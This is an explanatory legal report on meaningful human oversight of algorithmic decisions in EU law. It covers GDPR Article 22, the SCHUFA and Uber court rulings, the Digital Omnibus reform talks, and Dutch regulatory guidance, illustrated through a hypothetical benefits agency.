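# Meaningful human oversight of algorithmic decisions in national law and European standards

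## What is an algorithmic decision, and where can a person take part in it?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that an algorithm takes or helps to take. Tax offices, benefits agencies, banks and employers make such decisions every day, such as granting an allowance, refusing a loan, picking a tax return for a check or ranking job applicants. European lawmakers have mostly asked that a person take part in these decisions, rather than trying to stop them. The term for this is "human intervention" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act of 2024, and "meaningful human involvement" in a British statute of 2025. How much the person can do depends on the type of algorithm and on when the person enters the process.

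### Written rules and learned models

*Understanding algorithms* (2021), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when it calculates the answer to a question. The Dutch justice ministry's guidelines are about as broad. According to *Netherlands* (2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated administration, the guidelines cover any formula or model that a computer executes to make a prediction, or to make or inform a decision. Both definitions include many systems that few people would call AI.

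A simple algorithmic decision can be made with a decision tree, a series of if-then questions. Someone turns the conditions in a statute into questions that a computer can answer from a form. The Dutch Cultural Heritage Agency uses one to decide whether the owner of a listed house gets a grant. The Dutch cabinet wrote in *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), a letter in the papers of the Dutch House of Representatives, that such trees are often one-to-one translations of legislation and policy rules.

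Developers build a learned model, by contrast, from past cases whose outcomes they know. Software finds which features were associated with an outcome, such as an overpaid benefit, and produces a formula that scores each new case, so no official has written down the criteria. In deep learning, the formula has so many layers of calculation that the person assessing the result cannot tell which features counted most.

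A caseworker can redo a decision tree on paper, checking that the facts are right and that the question on the screen matches the article in the law. A learned score cannot be checked this way. If a model gives a claim a 30% chance of containing an error, the figure describes a group of similar claims, so checking this one claim does not show whether the score was right. The caseworker can still check the claim, but the model's quality shows only over hundreds of claims, which a single caseworker may never see together. The Court of Audit's two main worries about data are that old records may carry past practice into the present and that, if officials once treated some group differently, the model will adopt the bias. Neither problem is visible in one person's file.

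Technical complexity is a poor guide to which situation a reviewer is in, though. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives an example in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion for the state secretary responsible for taxes. Suppose a rule picks out everyone above a certain amount. If the amount is there because a statutory rate starts at that point, the rule applies the law to a fact. If it is there because people above it tend to carry some risk, the rule is profiling, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The code could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only "amount too high" would have to know why somebody chose the threshold to tell them apart.

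### The steps, and the places for a person

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims. A model scores each one for the likelihood of error or fraud, and the agency sends the 500 with the highest scores to caseworkers, who may cut or keep the payment. It pays the other 9,500 as claimed. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch public bodies already used algorithms in a similar way, for the initial selection of benefit applications. The Dutch foreign ministry sorts visa applications into those likely to succeed and those that are complex or high-risk, and an official then checks them.

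| Step | What happens at the agency | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agency gathers income, address and household records | Correct a record, or drop an unreliable source |
| Score or rule | The model turns each claim into a number | Choose the features and test for errors, before the system goes live |
| Selection | The top 500 go to caseworkers | Move the cut-off, or add some files at random |
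| Assessment | A caseworker opens the file and asks for documents | Form a view that departs from the score |
| Decision | The caseworker cuts or keeps the payment | Prevent a wrong cut before it takes effect |
| Objection | The claimant contests the result | Look again, and reverse it |

Most people picture the caseworker, who acts before each decision. The agency does not assign one to every claim because that would take too long. At twenty minutes a file, the 500 selected claims take about 170 hours, while all 10,000 would take more than 3,300, or roughly two years of one person's work. The algorithm therefore makes an important choice before any person is involved, because it selects which claims a caseworker will examine.

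*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines the problems this creates for the law. In a process with several stages, it is unclear where the decision is made. An early automated step can close off outcomes that a later human step cannot reopen, and some people may get no human input even when the process has plenty overall. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought the most significant difficulty was the law's focus on the final decision in the chain, since earlier automated decisions shape the choices that the last person sees. At the benefits agency, being among the 9,500 can hurt a claimant who asked for too little, because nobody will open that claimant's file.

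The model has also processed those 9,500. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a system that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99%, as low risk. On its reading, the human comes in after the computer has made its choice and before that choice has consequences. The agency's caseworker is in this position, after the selection and before any cut.

The Court of Audit found an agency whose algorithm flagged problems with applications without giving the reason, because the agency wanted its assessors to do their own checks. This keeps assessors from simply following the algorithm, but it also means they can't notice when an application was flagged for a bad reason.

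Other people can take part without handling individual cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes human judgment during design, during live operation and in audits afterwards. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS considers live oversight the most consequential, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. It also wants systems to refer cases to a person when needed. Software that checks benefit claims should pass a case to an official when, for instance, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared.

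Someone who monitors many decisions works with logs and samples. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example sample rate and asks that the sample include both positive and negative outcomes. For the benefits agency, that would mean 1,000 logs. If the agency sampled evenly across all claims, about 950 of them would come from claims that no caseworker had opened. Reviewing those logs is probably the agency's only routine way to learn what the model misses.

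Acting after a complaint costs less but reaches fewer people, because claimants must first know that something went wrong. The EDPS observes that people are not always aware that an automated system has dealt with them. People are also unlikely to object to errors in their favour, such as overpayments.

Finally, a person can take part by controlling the system as a whole. The EDPS checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is badly designed and should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risks.

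### The layers of rules

Four kinds of text govern such an agency. The first is the EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state, as if the national parliament had passed it. The GDPR is one, and its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act is another, and it imposes duties on those who build or use high-risk AI systems.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the cases in which the GDPR permits automated decisions: the person expressly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or EU or national law authorises them. A parliament can therefore allow automated decisions that the GDPR would otherwise prohibit, provided that there are suitable safeguards.

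Guidance ranks below statute and explains how a regulator interprets the law. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), on the government website Digital Government, presents the Dutch authority's guidelines on meaningful human intervention to an international readership. Organisations tend to follow guidance because the regulator that wrote it may inspect them, but courts make the final decision on what the law means. The Dutch authority acknowledges in its 2024 opinion that whether a decision affects someone "significantly" is a question of EU law, which a national regulator neither can nor may settle exhaustively.

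Technical standards are voluntary rules that experts write in standards bodies. When the European Commission asks the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard and later cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity. A provider (the developer or seller of a system) who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers unless the authorities prove otherwise. Human oversight is one of the topics the Commission has assigned to the two bodies, whose joint committee for AI is JTC 21. At the benefits agency, a standard may well influence whether the caseworker's screen has an override button more than the statute does.

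### From a French scandal to the GDPR

In the 1970s, a press report revealed that the French government planned to link its records on citizens through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The uproar led to *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*, which Lanna (2026), in *France*, identifies as the source of the first French standards for public algorithms. Section 2 barred public and private decisions appraising human conduct from resting solely on automatic processing of data describing a person's profile or personality. Courts could not base such decisions on that processing even in part. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic used against them.

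*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) examines the parliamentary report behind the law. The legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their humane character. They acknowledged that human decisions were fallible too, but worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", which they saw largely as a future danger.

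Few countries copied the rule until the European Commission took it up. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) identifies two concerns in the Commission's drafting papers. One was that people would lose their say if institutions judged them by their "data shadow". The other was that officials would give too much weight to a result that looked objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. Psychologists and lawyers now call the second concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

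The result was Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. A directive, unlike a regulation, requires each member state to pass its own law, so a rule that had been particular to France spread across the EU. Article 15 covered decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects that were based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave quickly identified "solely" as a weakness. Humans write every program, so under a strict reading the article would cover no decisions. Bygrave thought the sensible test was whether a person had any real influence on the outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study by Zuiderveen Borgesius first published in 2018, reports that Article 15 was little used in practice.

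The European Parliament wanted the GDPR to go further than the directive it replaced. Its 2014 text would have barred profiling with legal or significant effects if it was based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise, Article 22, kept only "solely". Much of the later argument about how much a human reviewer must contribute would have been different if "predominantly" had stayed.

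### Control over a decision, control over algorithms

The French Act also contains a different kind of control, which lets the public see what is going on. Sections 22 and 23 required the new data protection commission to keep a public list of processing activities and report every year to the president and parliament. These duties do not help an individual claimant with a particular decision.

Debates about "human control" mix these two meanings. One is a person's review of a single decision, such as whether a claimant should lose a payment. The other is society's control over which systems exist, what they do to people in general and who may stop them. Article 22 is mainly about the first. *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* ("human grip on algorithms"), a memorandum by the Dutch MP Middendorp (2019), addresses the second and proposes transparency, reporting by the organisations that use algorithms,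 and a public supervisor.

Either can exist without the other. Suppose the agency's model scores single parents too high. Caseworkers could decide every file correctly and still not notice, because the skew is in which claimants were selected. Finding it requires comparing the 500 selected claimants with the 9,500 others. That comparison would not show a statistician whether a caseworker misread one claimant's rent contract.

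In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that officials were closely involved wherever the algorithms it analysed supported a judgment on a case. It also found that virtually no ministry had a complete list of the algorithms it used, so ministers could not deal with the risks in time. The Court wrote that there was always a "human in the loop", by which it meant that people took part in the algorithms' learning process. That is different from both judging cases and overseeing which algorithms are used. In 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Around half had not had a proper risk assessment, according to *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (Dutch News, 2024).

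## When does EU data protection law treat a decision as made by a machine?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person has a real influence on the outcome. Organisations making such decisions need one of three legal grounds and must offer safeguards, including a human being to turn to. Organisations whose decisions fall outside the article need only meet the GDPR's general duties, such as using accurate data and treating people fairly. Companies and agencies therefore have an incentive to say that a person decides, and much of the litigation is about whether that is true.

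### The conditions, the exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what the GDPR means, reads this as three conditions that must all be met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

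The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the numbered explanations that precede the regulation's articles, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The recital also states that a decision may include a "measure", and the Court has relied on that to read "decision" broadly.

To assess a decision's effects, lawyers usually start from WP251, the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*. The Article 29 Working Party of national data protection authorities adopted the final version in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed it that May. Under the guidelines, a decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by cancelling a contract, granting or denying housing benefit, or refusing entry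 to a country. Similarly significant effects include losing access to credit, a job or a university place. Most targeted advertising does not have such effects, but the regulators thought it could if, say, a lender kept showing high-interest loans to someone it knew to be in financial trouble.

Neither kind of effect has to be harmful. A computer that grants housing benefit changes the claimant's legal position as much as one that refuses it.

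Article 22 is worded as a "right", so companies could argue that it protects only people who invoke it. The regulators rejected this in WP251 and read the article as a general prohibition. The Court took the same view in 2023, so the prohibition applies equally to people who never find out that a computer made the decision.

The prohibition gives way to contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but each ground is narrower than it sounds:

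- **Contract.** WP251 treats an automated decision as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Its example of real necessity is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for a vacancy and cannot sift them by hand.
- **Law.** The authorising statute must itself contain suitable measures to protect people.
- **Consent.** It must be free, which is hard to show when a bank or a public authority holds most of the power.

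If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, Article 22(4) allows it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again requires safeguards.

Where an organisation relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision, Article 22(3) guarantees the person at least human intervention, a chance to put their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a statute authorises, for which the legislature chooses the safeguards. Whether a benefits claimant can insist on a human reviewer therefore depends largely on national law.

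Article 22 therefore does not apply when a person really assesses the case before the decision. If a person reviews the decision afterwards, at the claimant's request, that review is a safeguard within Article 22, and the decision remains solely automated.

### Token involvement

According to the regulators' guidelines, WP251, a controller (the organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data) cannot avoid Article 22's prohibition on solely automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also told controllers to record, in their data protection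 impact assessment, how far a person is involved and at what stage.

WP251 does not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned in much the same way in three judgments of 4 April 2023. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them from Britain, brought the cases with the support of a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies ran their European business through Dutch entities.

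In one of the cases, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that specialised staff investigated these signs and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court concluded that the human part was little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what its employees did or what qualifications and knowledge they had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. The effect on drivers was also serious enough to meet the legal test, because losing the account meant losing the income from it.

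The outcome depended on evidence of what the two people who signed off on the deactivation had contributed. The court expected the company to supply that evidence, since a driver has no way of knowing what happened in an office in another country.

The other two judgments concerned more routine decisions that software makes many times a day. The court found that the platforms' ride allocation and pricing involved solely automated decisions, as did scores such as Ola's "fraud probability score" and "earnings profile". A single lost ride matters little, but together these decisions determine what a driver earns. The companies had to explain how the systems worked, and the court rejected their argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects a later fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22.

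### When the score is the decision

In the Uber case, one company owned the software and employed the staff. Credit scoring usually involves two companies, and until December 2023 each could say the other was responsible. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to banks and shops. A woman whom the Court calls OQ was refused a loan after a lender received SCHUFA's information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it merely informed its customers, who took the decisions.

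The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The Wiesbaden court reported that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the Court held that the automated calculation of a credit score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The broad meaning of "decision" supported this, but the more important argument was that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally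 couldn't give one because it didn't calculate the score. SCHUFA would have the explanation but no duty under Article 22. Treating the score as the decision puts that duty on SCHUFA, which can fulfil it.

SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three grounds. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but pointed out that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis.

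The SCHUFA judgment weakens a distinction drawn in WP251. The regulators said that Article 22 covers a loan refusal that an algorithm makes automatically, but not a loan decision that a human makes using an automated profile. After SCHUFA, the second process can also contain a solely automated decision, made one step earlier by another company.

The ruling's reach is less clear, partly because the Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but that was a clear case. Suppose 100 applicants have low scores and a bank refuses 95 of them, but its staff would have refused 90 of those 95 based on payslips alone. The bank's decisions match the score in 95% of cases, but the score changed the outcome in only 5%. The Court did not say which figure matters, and a credit agency will rarely know either one for each of its customers.

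It is also uncertain whether the ruling applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it. The argument about the gap in protection is much weaker in that case, since the organisation holds all the information and cannot send the person elsewhere for it. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved, and it would be odd if a bank could escape the ruling by building its own model. The Court also referred to contracts, while public authorities mostly act under statute. Dutch lawyers have debated in detail whether selecting someone for a fraud check can be a decision in its own right, and a later section covers that debate.

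If the credit score counts as the decision, the duty to provide human intervention falls on the credit agency. The agency's employee can correct the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and the bank's employee may not know how the score was produced.

### Explaining the logic

SCHUFA's refusal to reveal its weights raised the question of what a credit agency must tell the people it scores, which the Court answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK enough information. When she tried to enforce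 that ruling, the City of Vienna's administration refused because it considered that the agency had complied. A Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

The Court held that the agency must explain to CK, concisely and in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A complicated model does not excuse the controller from explaining. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. CK might be told, for example, that her score would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer.

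The Court held that if a controller considers the information a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also held that national law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a business secret is involved.

The Court saw the explanation as a condition for using the safeguards in Article 22(3), because people who don't know why a decision went against them can hardly contest it or put forward a useful point of view. The explanation also matters for human oversight, because an employee whom CK asks to reconsider can do little with only a score.

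### The test at the benefits agency

At the benefits agency from the previous section, a model scores 10,000 claims and sends the 500 with the highest scores to caseworkers. One of those 500 claims comes from a person whose reported income does not match the tax records.

In one version of the agency, the caseworker spends twenty minutes on the file. She sees the mismatch, asks for payslips and discovers that an employer reported the same month twice. She keeps the payment as it was, though she could have cut it, as her colleagues sometimes do. She received the file because of its score, but her own assessment determined the payment, so Article 22 does not cover the payment decision.

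In the other version, the screen shows "high risk" and a proposed cut, with a button to confirm. The caseworker has thirty seconds per file, cannot see the payslips, and needs a supervisor's permission to change the proposal. All 500 files take a little over four hours. An official's name appears beside every cut in the agency's records, as in the first version. Under WP251 and the reasoning in the Uber case, the decisions are solely automated, because nobody with the information and the freedom to change them has reviewed them.

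| Claims | What determines the payment | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 selected, with a real assessment | The caseworker's findings | Does not cover the decision on payment; after SCHUFA, the earlier selection is open to argument |
| 500 selected, with a signature | The model's proposal | Applies |
| 9,500 paid without a check | The system | Applies on its wording, since a grant has legal effects |

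The agency needs a legal basis for automating the claims in the last two rows. It has no contract with claimants, and people who depend on a benefit can hardly give free consent, so in practice it needs a statute that authorises the automated decision and lays down safeguards. Even if the agency adds excellent caseworkers for the 500 claims, it still needs a legal basis for the other 9,500.

Real agencies fall between the two versions. A caseworker might have five minutes, some of the documents and a formal right to disagree that few colleagues use. WP251 covers such cases only in general terms. The next section describes the conditions that regulators have since worked out.

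### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the first two paragraphs and leave the safeguards in paragraph 3 unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) shows the proposed wording beside member states' remarks.

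The new opening would replace the "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision with a rule that allows such a decision "only where" one of the three grounds applies. Logically, this permits the same decisions as before. The new wording could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a person has a clearer claim under a rule phrased as their right.

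The other change went further. The contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under WP251, the operator in CK's phone contract case has to ask whether a less intrusive method, perhaps an employee looking at her payment history, would work as well. The Commission's accompanying recital 38 provided that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent the company from automating. If several equally effective automated solutions existed, the company should choose the least intrusive. The operator would thus have to compare automated solutions only with each other, and no longer with a decision by an employee.

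The Commission also proposed to exempt controllers from the duty to inform people in certain simple, low-risk relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client. The exemption would not apply to controllers that make solely automated decisions.

Germany objected to the contract clause at the end of January 2026 by entering a scrutiny reservation, which signals that a government has not yet accepted a text. It feared that companies would misread the clause as letting them leave a non-automated decision out of the necessity test, even though such a decision might be less intrusive.

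The first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the whole amendment to Article 22. The Council's rotating Presidency drafts such compromises for the governments negotiating there. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the removal of this and other changes to core parts of the GDPR.

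Not all governments shared that relief. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (March 2026), Austria said it could support the deletion. Latvia considered it important to keep the amendment and continue clarifying it for legal certainty. Sweden asked the Presidency to explain why it had deleted the Commission's text.

Spain said the blanket ban seemed obsolete and proposed a different article, under which decisions may rest "solely or substantially" on automated processing, without any list of grounds. In exchange, the safeguards would cover far more decisions. Anyone subject to such a decision would have a right to human intervention, to be heard, to challenge the result and to receive a clear explanation of the criteria and deciding factors, even if a person had also taken part. Spain cited the Court's recent case law and asked for clarification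 of human oversight after the decision, along the lines of documents by the Dutch data protection authority and the EDPS.

The word "substantially" recalls the European Parliament's failed 2014 wording, "solely or predominantly", but Parliament wanted to restrict more decisions, whereas Spain would permit all of them and attach conditions. Under the Spanish text, it would matter much less legally whether the benefits agency's caseworker had reviewed a decision or only pressed the confirm button, because the claimant would have the same rights either way. The agency would also no longer need to find a legal ground before automating, and that requirement is the only part of Article 22 that can stop a system before it harms anyone.

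In its second set of comments, an addendum to the same Council of the EU consultation, Germany now wanted recital 38 restored, but without the word "automated" in the sentence about equally effective solutions. Germany accepted that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it. With the word deleted, however, the company would also have to consider human assessment, and prefer it if it were equally effective and less intrusive. Germany noted that the EDPB and the EDPS had recommended the same wording in their joint opinion on the package.

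The deletion helps only if somebody takes "equally effective" seriously, because a phone company can always reply that an employee is slower and costs more. Spain wanted to give controllers some discretion in this assessment. Germany took care over recital 38, but its general aims for the package include excluding small and medium-sized enterprises and low-risk processing from the GDPR's scope, as far as higher-ranking law allows. Article 22 would then not apply to a small lender excluded from the GDPR.

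In April the Presidency brought the amendment back in a milder form. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that leaves the GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, the prohibition and the three exceptions unchanged. The clarification about contracts moves entirely into recital 38, under which an automated decision could count as necessary even if it could also be taken without a computer. This is weaker than the Commission's clause, and a recital cannot override an article. But companies would certainly cite it, and a court that now hesitates over the necessity test might follow it.

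The April text would also require national authorities to refrain from issuing guidelines on topics the EDPB has already addressed, which could affect human oversight more than recital 38. The EDPB has endorsed WP251, which briefly covers human involvement. On a strict reading, national authorities might therefore no longer be able to publish detailed guidance on human intervention like the Dutch authority's, which Spain held up as a model.

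The governments were due to settle their position in June. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech industry association AAVIT, the item came off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time. The group also included the Czech Republic, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating mandate on 21 October.

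The mandate's wording of Article 22 is harder to establish than that of the earlier drafts. SCL, a British association for technology law, summarised the mandate's changes to the GDPR, from pseudonymisation to the deadline for reporting data breaches, without mentioning automated decisions. The April approach may well have survived, since a return to the Commission's version would probably have attracted notice, but an omission from a summary is weak evidence. The authoritative source is the agreed text, Council document ST 14756/26, which White links to in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

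The European Parliament must agree as well. Its industry and civil liberties committees are jointly responsible (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*), and their joint draft report came out on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the GDPR safeguards on automated decision-making set out in an earlier draft. A draft report is a starting point for amendments and does not commit the Parliament. On 25 October, four days after the Council's agreement, the Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Any change to Article 22 has to come out of talks between the two institutions, which cannot start until the Parliament adopts a position.

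## What makes a person's involvement meaningful?

A caseworker could have, on paper, the authority, competence and data that the EU's regulators ask for in WP251 and still get two minutes per file, a red warning on her screen and a manager who counts finished cases. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to describe such working conditions in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft open for comments until 6 April 2025. The final guidance followed in July and kept the draft's four parts: the person, technology and design, process, and governance. The questions and examples that follow come from the draft.

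The authority wrote for people who design reviews and for those who carry them out, whom it calls assessors. It warned against using its questions as a checklist, because not all of them suit every process.

The benefits agency's symbolic review is a good test case for them. A caseworker has thirty seconds to confirm the proposed cut for each of the 500 selected claims.

### The person

An algorithm can use only the data it receives, and the authority gives everyday examples of the problems this causes. A misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. An address field is empty because the claimant has a protected address. Software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late on the day he went to the dentist. A person with the right information would quickly spot any of these problems.

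An organisation therefore has to ask whether its assessors have, or can obtain, more information than the algorithm uses. It also has to ask whether they can correct, supplement or disregard the algorithm's data, whether they know which factors it uses, and whether they could make the decision without it. If assessors have no room to judge what is relevant, the authority thinks the decision may still count as solely automated. But it sets limits on gathering more information, because data protection law restricts how much an agency may collect and a claimant may find a request for more documents itself unpleasant.

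The authority's example of failure here is a job interview. Software infers leadership qualities from an applicant's writing style and gives her a score of 9. The interviewer thinks she lacks those qualities, but he has only his experience to go on, and he starts to doubt himself because he has no score of his own to set against the software's. He may defer to the software even though he has the competence and the authority to reject her.

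At the benefits agency, the caseworker now gets the claim form, the payslips and the tax record, and she may phone the claimant. Reading the documents takes about six minutes, whereas she used to have about 30 seconds for the whole file. She also gets training. The authority suggests testing whether assessors know how the output changes when one variable changes, which groups the algorithm flags more often, and how often it is wrong. It cites an Austrian case in which a court required such training so that staff would not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. If the agency's caseworkers learn that 70 of every 100 claims the model flags contain no error, they will read "high risk" differently.

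In some fields nobody can master both the subject and the software. For medical decisions, for example, the authority suggests a team in which specialists in the algorithm work with the people who decide about the patient.

### Technology and design

People tend to hold on to whatever they see first, an effect called anchoring. If the screen opens with "potential fraudster", the assessor reads everything after it in that light. A red score can also suggest guilt. If the screen shows only a bare figure such as 0.5, the assessor can't tell what it rests on or how it compares with other scores. The order of a list can also do harm. If a system sorts people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

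The authority advises designers to go through a case with an assessor and check what she sees first, whether she has too little information or more than she can take in, and whether the figures on screen are explained and she can correct them. It also advises them to ask whether assessors had any say in the design.

The authority's example of failure is the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. According to the authority, the screen did not clearly show which way the aircraft was flying and did not show its speed at all, so the crew compared data by hand and made calculations on scrap paper. They had the power to hold fire and most of the relevant data.

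The agency redesigns its screen to have two stages. The first shows the claim form, the payslips and the tax record side by side, without a score. The caseworker notes whether she would provisionally pay, cut, or ask the claimant. The second stage opens only after that and gives the model's reason in words, such as "the tax record shows €1,800 more income than the claim form". It also shows the source and date of each figure, with a button for correcting them. In this file she has already seen that the employer reported March's income twice, so she corrects the record.

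The proposed cut disappears altogether. The model estimates how likely a claim is to contain an error, which is no basis for deciding how much the claimant should get.

Routine is harder to prevent through design. The authority suggests using control questions, varying the presentation, and mixing in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot trust the selection blindly. The agency adds 50 random files to the 500 that the model selected. A caseworker who assumes that the model picked the file in front of her will still be right ten times out of eleven, so hiding the score removes only part of the suspicion. To remove more of it, the agency would have to add hundreds of files, each of which would take as much time as a selected file.

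### Process

The authority does not set an ideal number of minutes for a review, because the right number depends on the decision. It asks organisations how long assessors usually take, how that compares with the stakes, and whether they must finish a minimum number of files each day. It also asks when the person becomes involved. Involvement is usually weakest when the person checks a finished output, especially if nobody can see how the algorithm reached it, although a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful.

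For the agency, a realistic file could look like this. The minutes are illustrative.

| Step | On the screen | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Claim form, payslips, tax record | 6 |
| Note a provisional view | Pay, cut or ask | 1 |
| Compare with the model | Its reason in words, sources and dates, a correction button | 3 |
| Contact the claimant | Phone number and a link for sending documents | 5 on average (20 minutes in one file out of four) |
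| Decide and give reasons | "Keep" and "change" buttons of equal size, a text field | 5 |

That comes to 20 minutes per claim, up from half a minute. An agency that can pay for only half the hours this takes should select 250 claims and still spend 20 minutes on each. Managers are more likely to keep the longer list and shorten the reviews, because selecting fewer claims looks like less enforcement, while faster reviews go unnoticed.

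An organisation should also check whether its assessors can use their formal authority in practice, by asking how often they go against the algorithm, how easy that is, and what happens to them afterwards. The authority's main example is the Polish employment service, which used an algorithm to profile job seekers. Every adviser had the formal power to change a profile, but they rarely did. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS, which discusses the same system in its 2025 paper on human oversight, adds that the advisers had too much work and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

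So the agency no longer makes caseworkers ask a supervisor before they depart from the model. It also asks them for a sentence of reasons whether they keep the payment or cut it, because asking only when they disagree with the model would slightly discourage disagreement. It replaces the daily minimum with a maximum of 18 files, or six hours of review. The 2026 EDPS checklist recommends such a maximum for each shift, and that operators do no other tasks while they oversee a system.

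### Governance

The last part concerns the organisation rather than the assessor. Responsibility for an algorithm should stay with the organisation, and the authority asks whether it has a written policy on human intervention, has tested the system with assessors, and has carried out a data protection impact assessment that includes the views of assessors and the people concerned. After the launch, the organisation should monitor whether the human review works.

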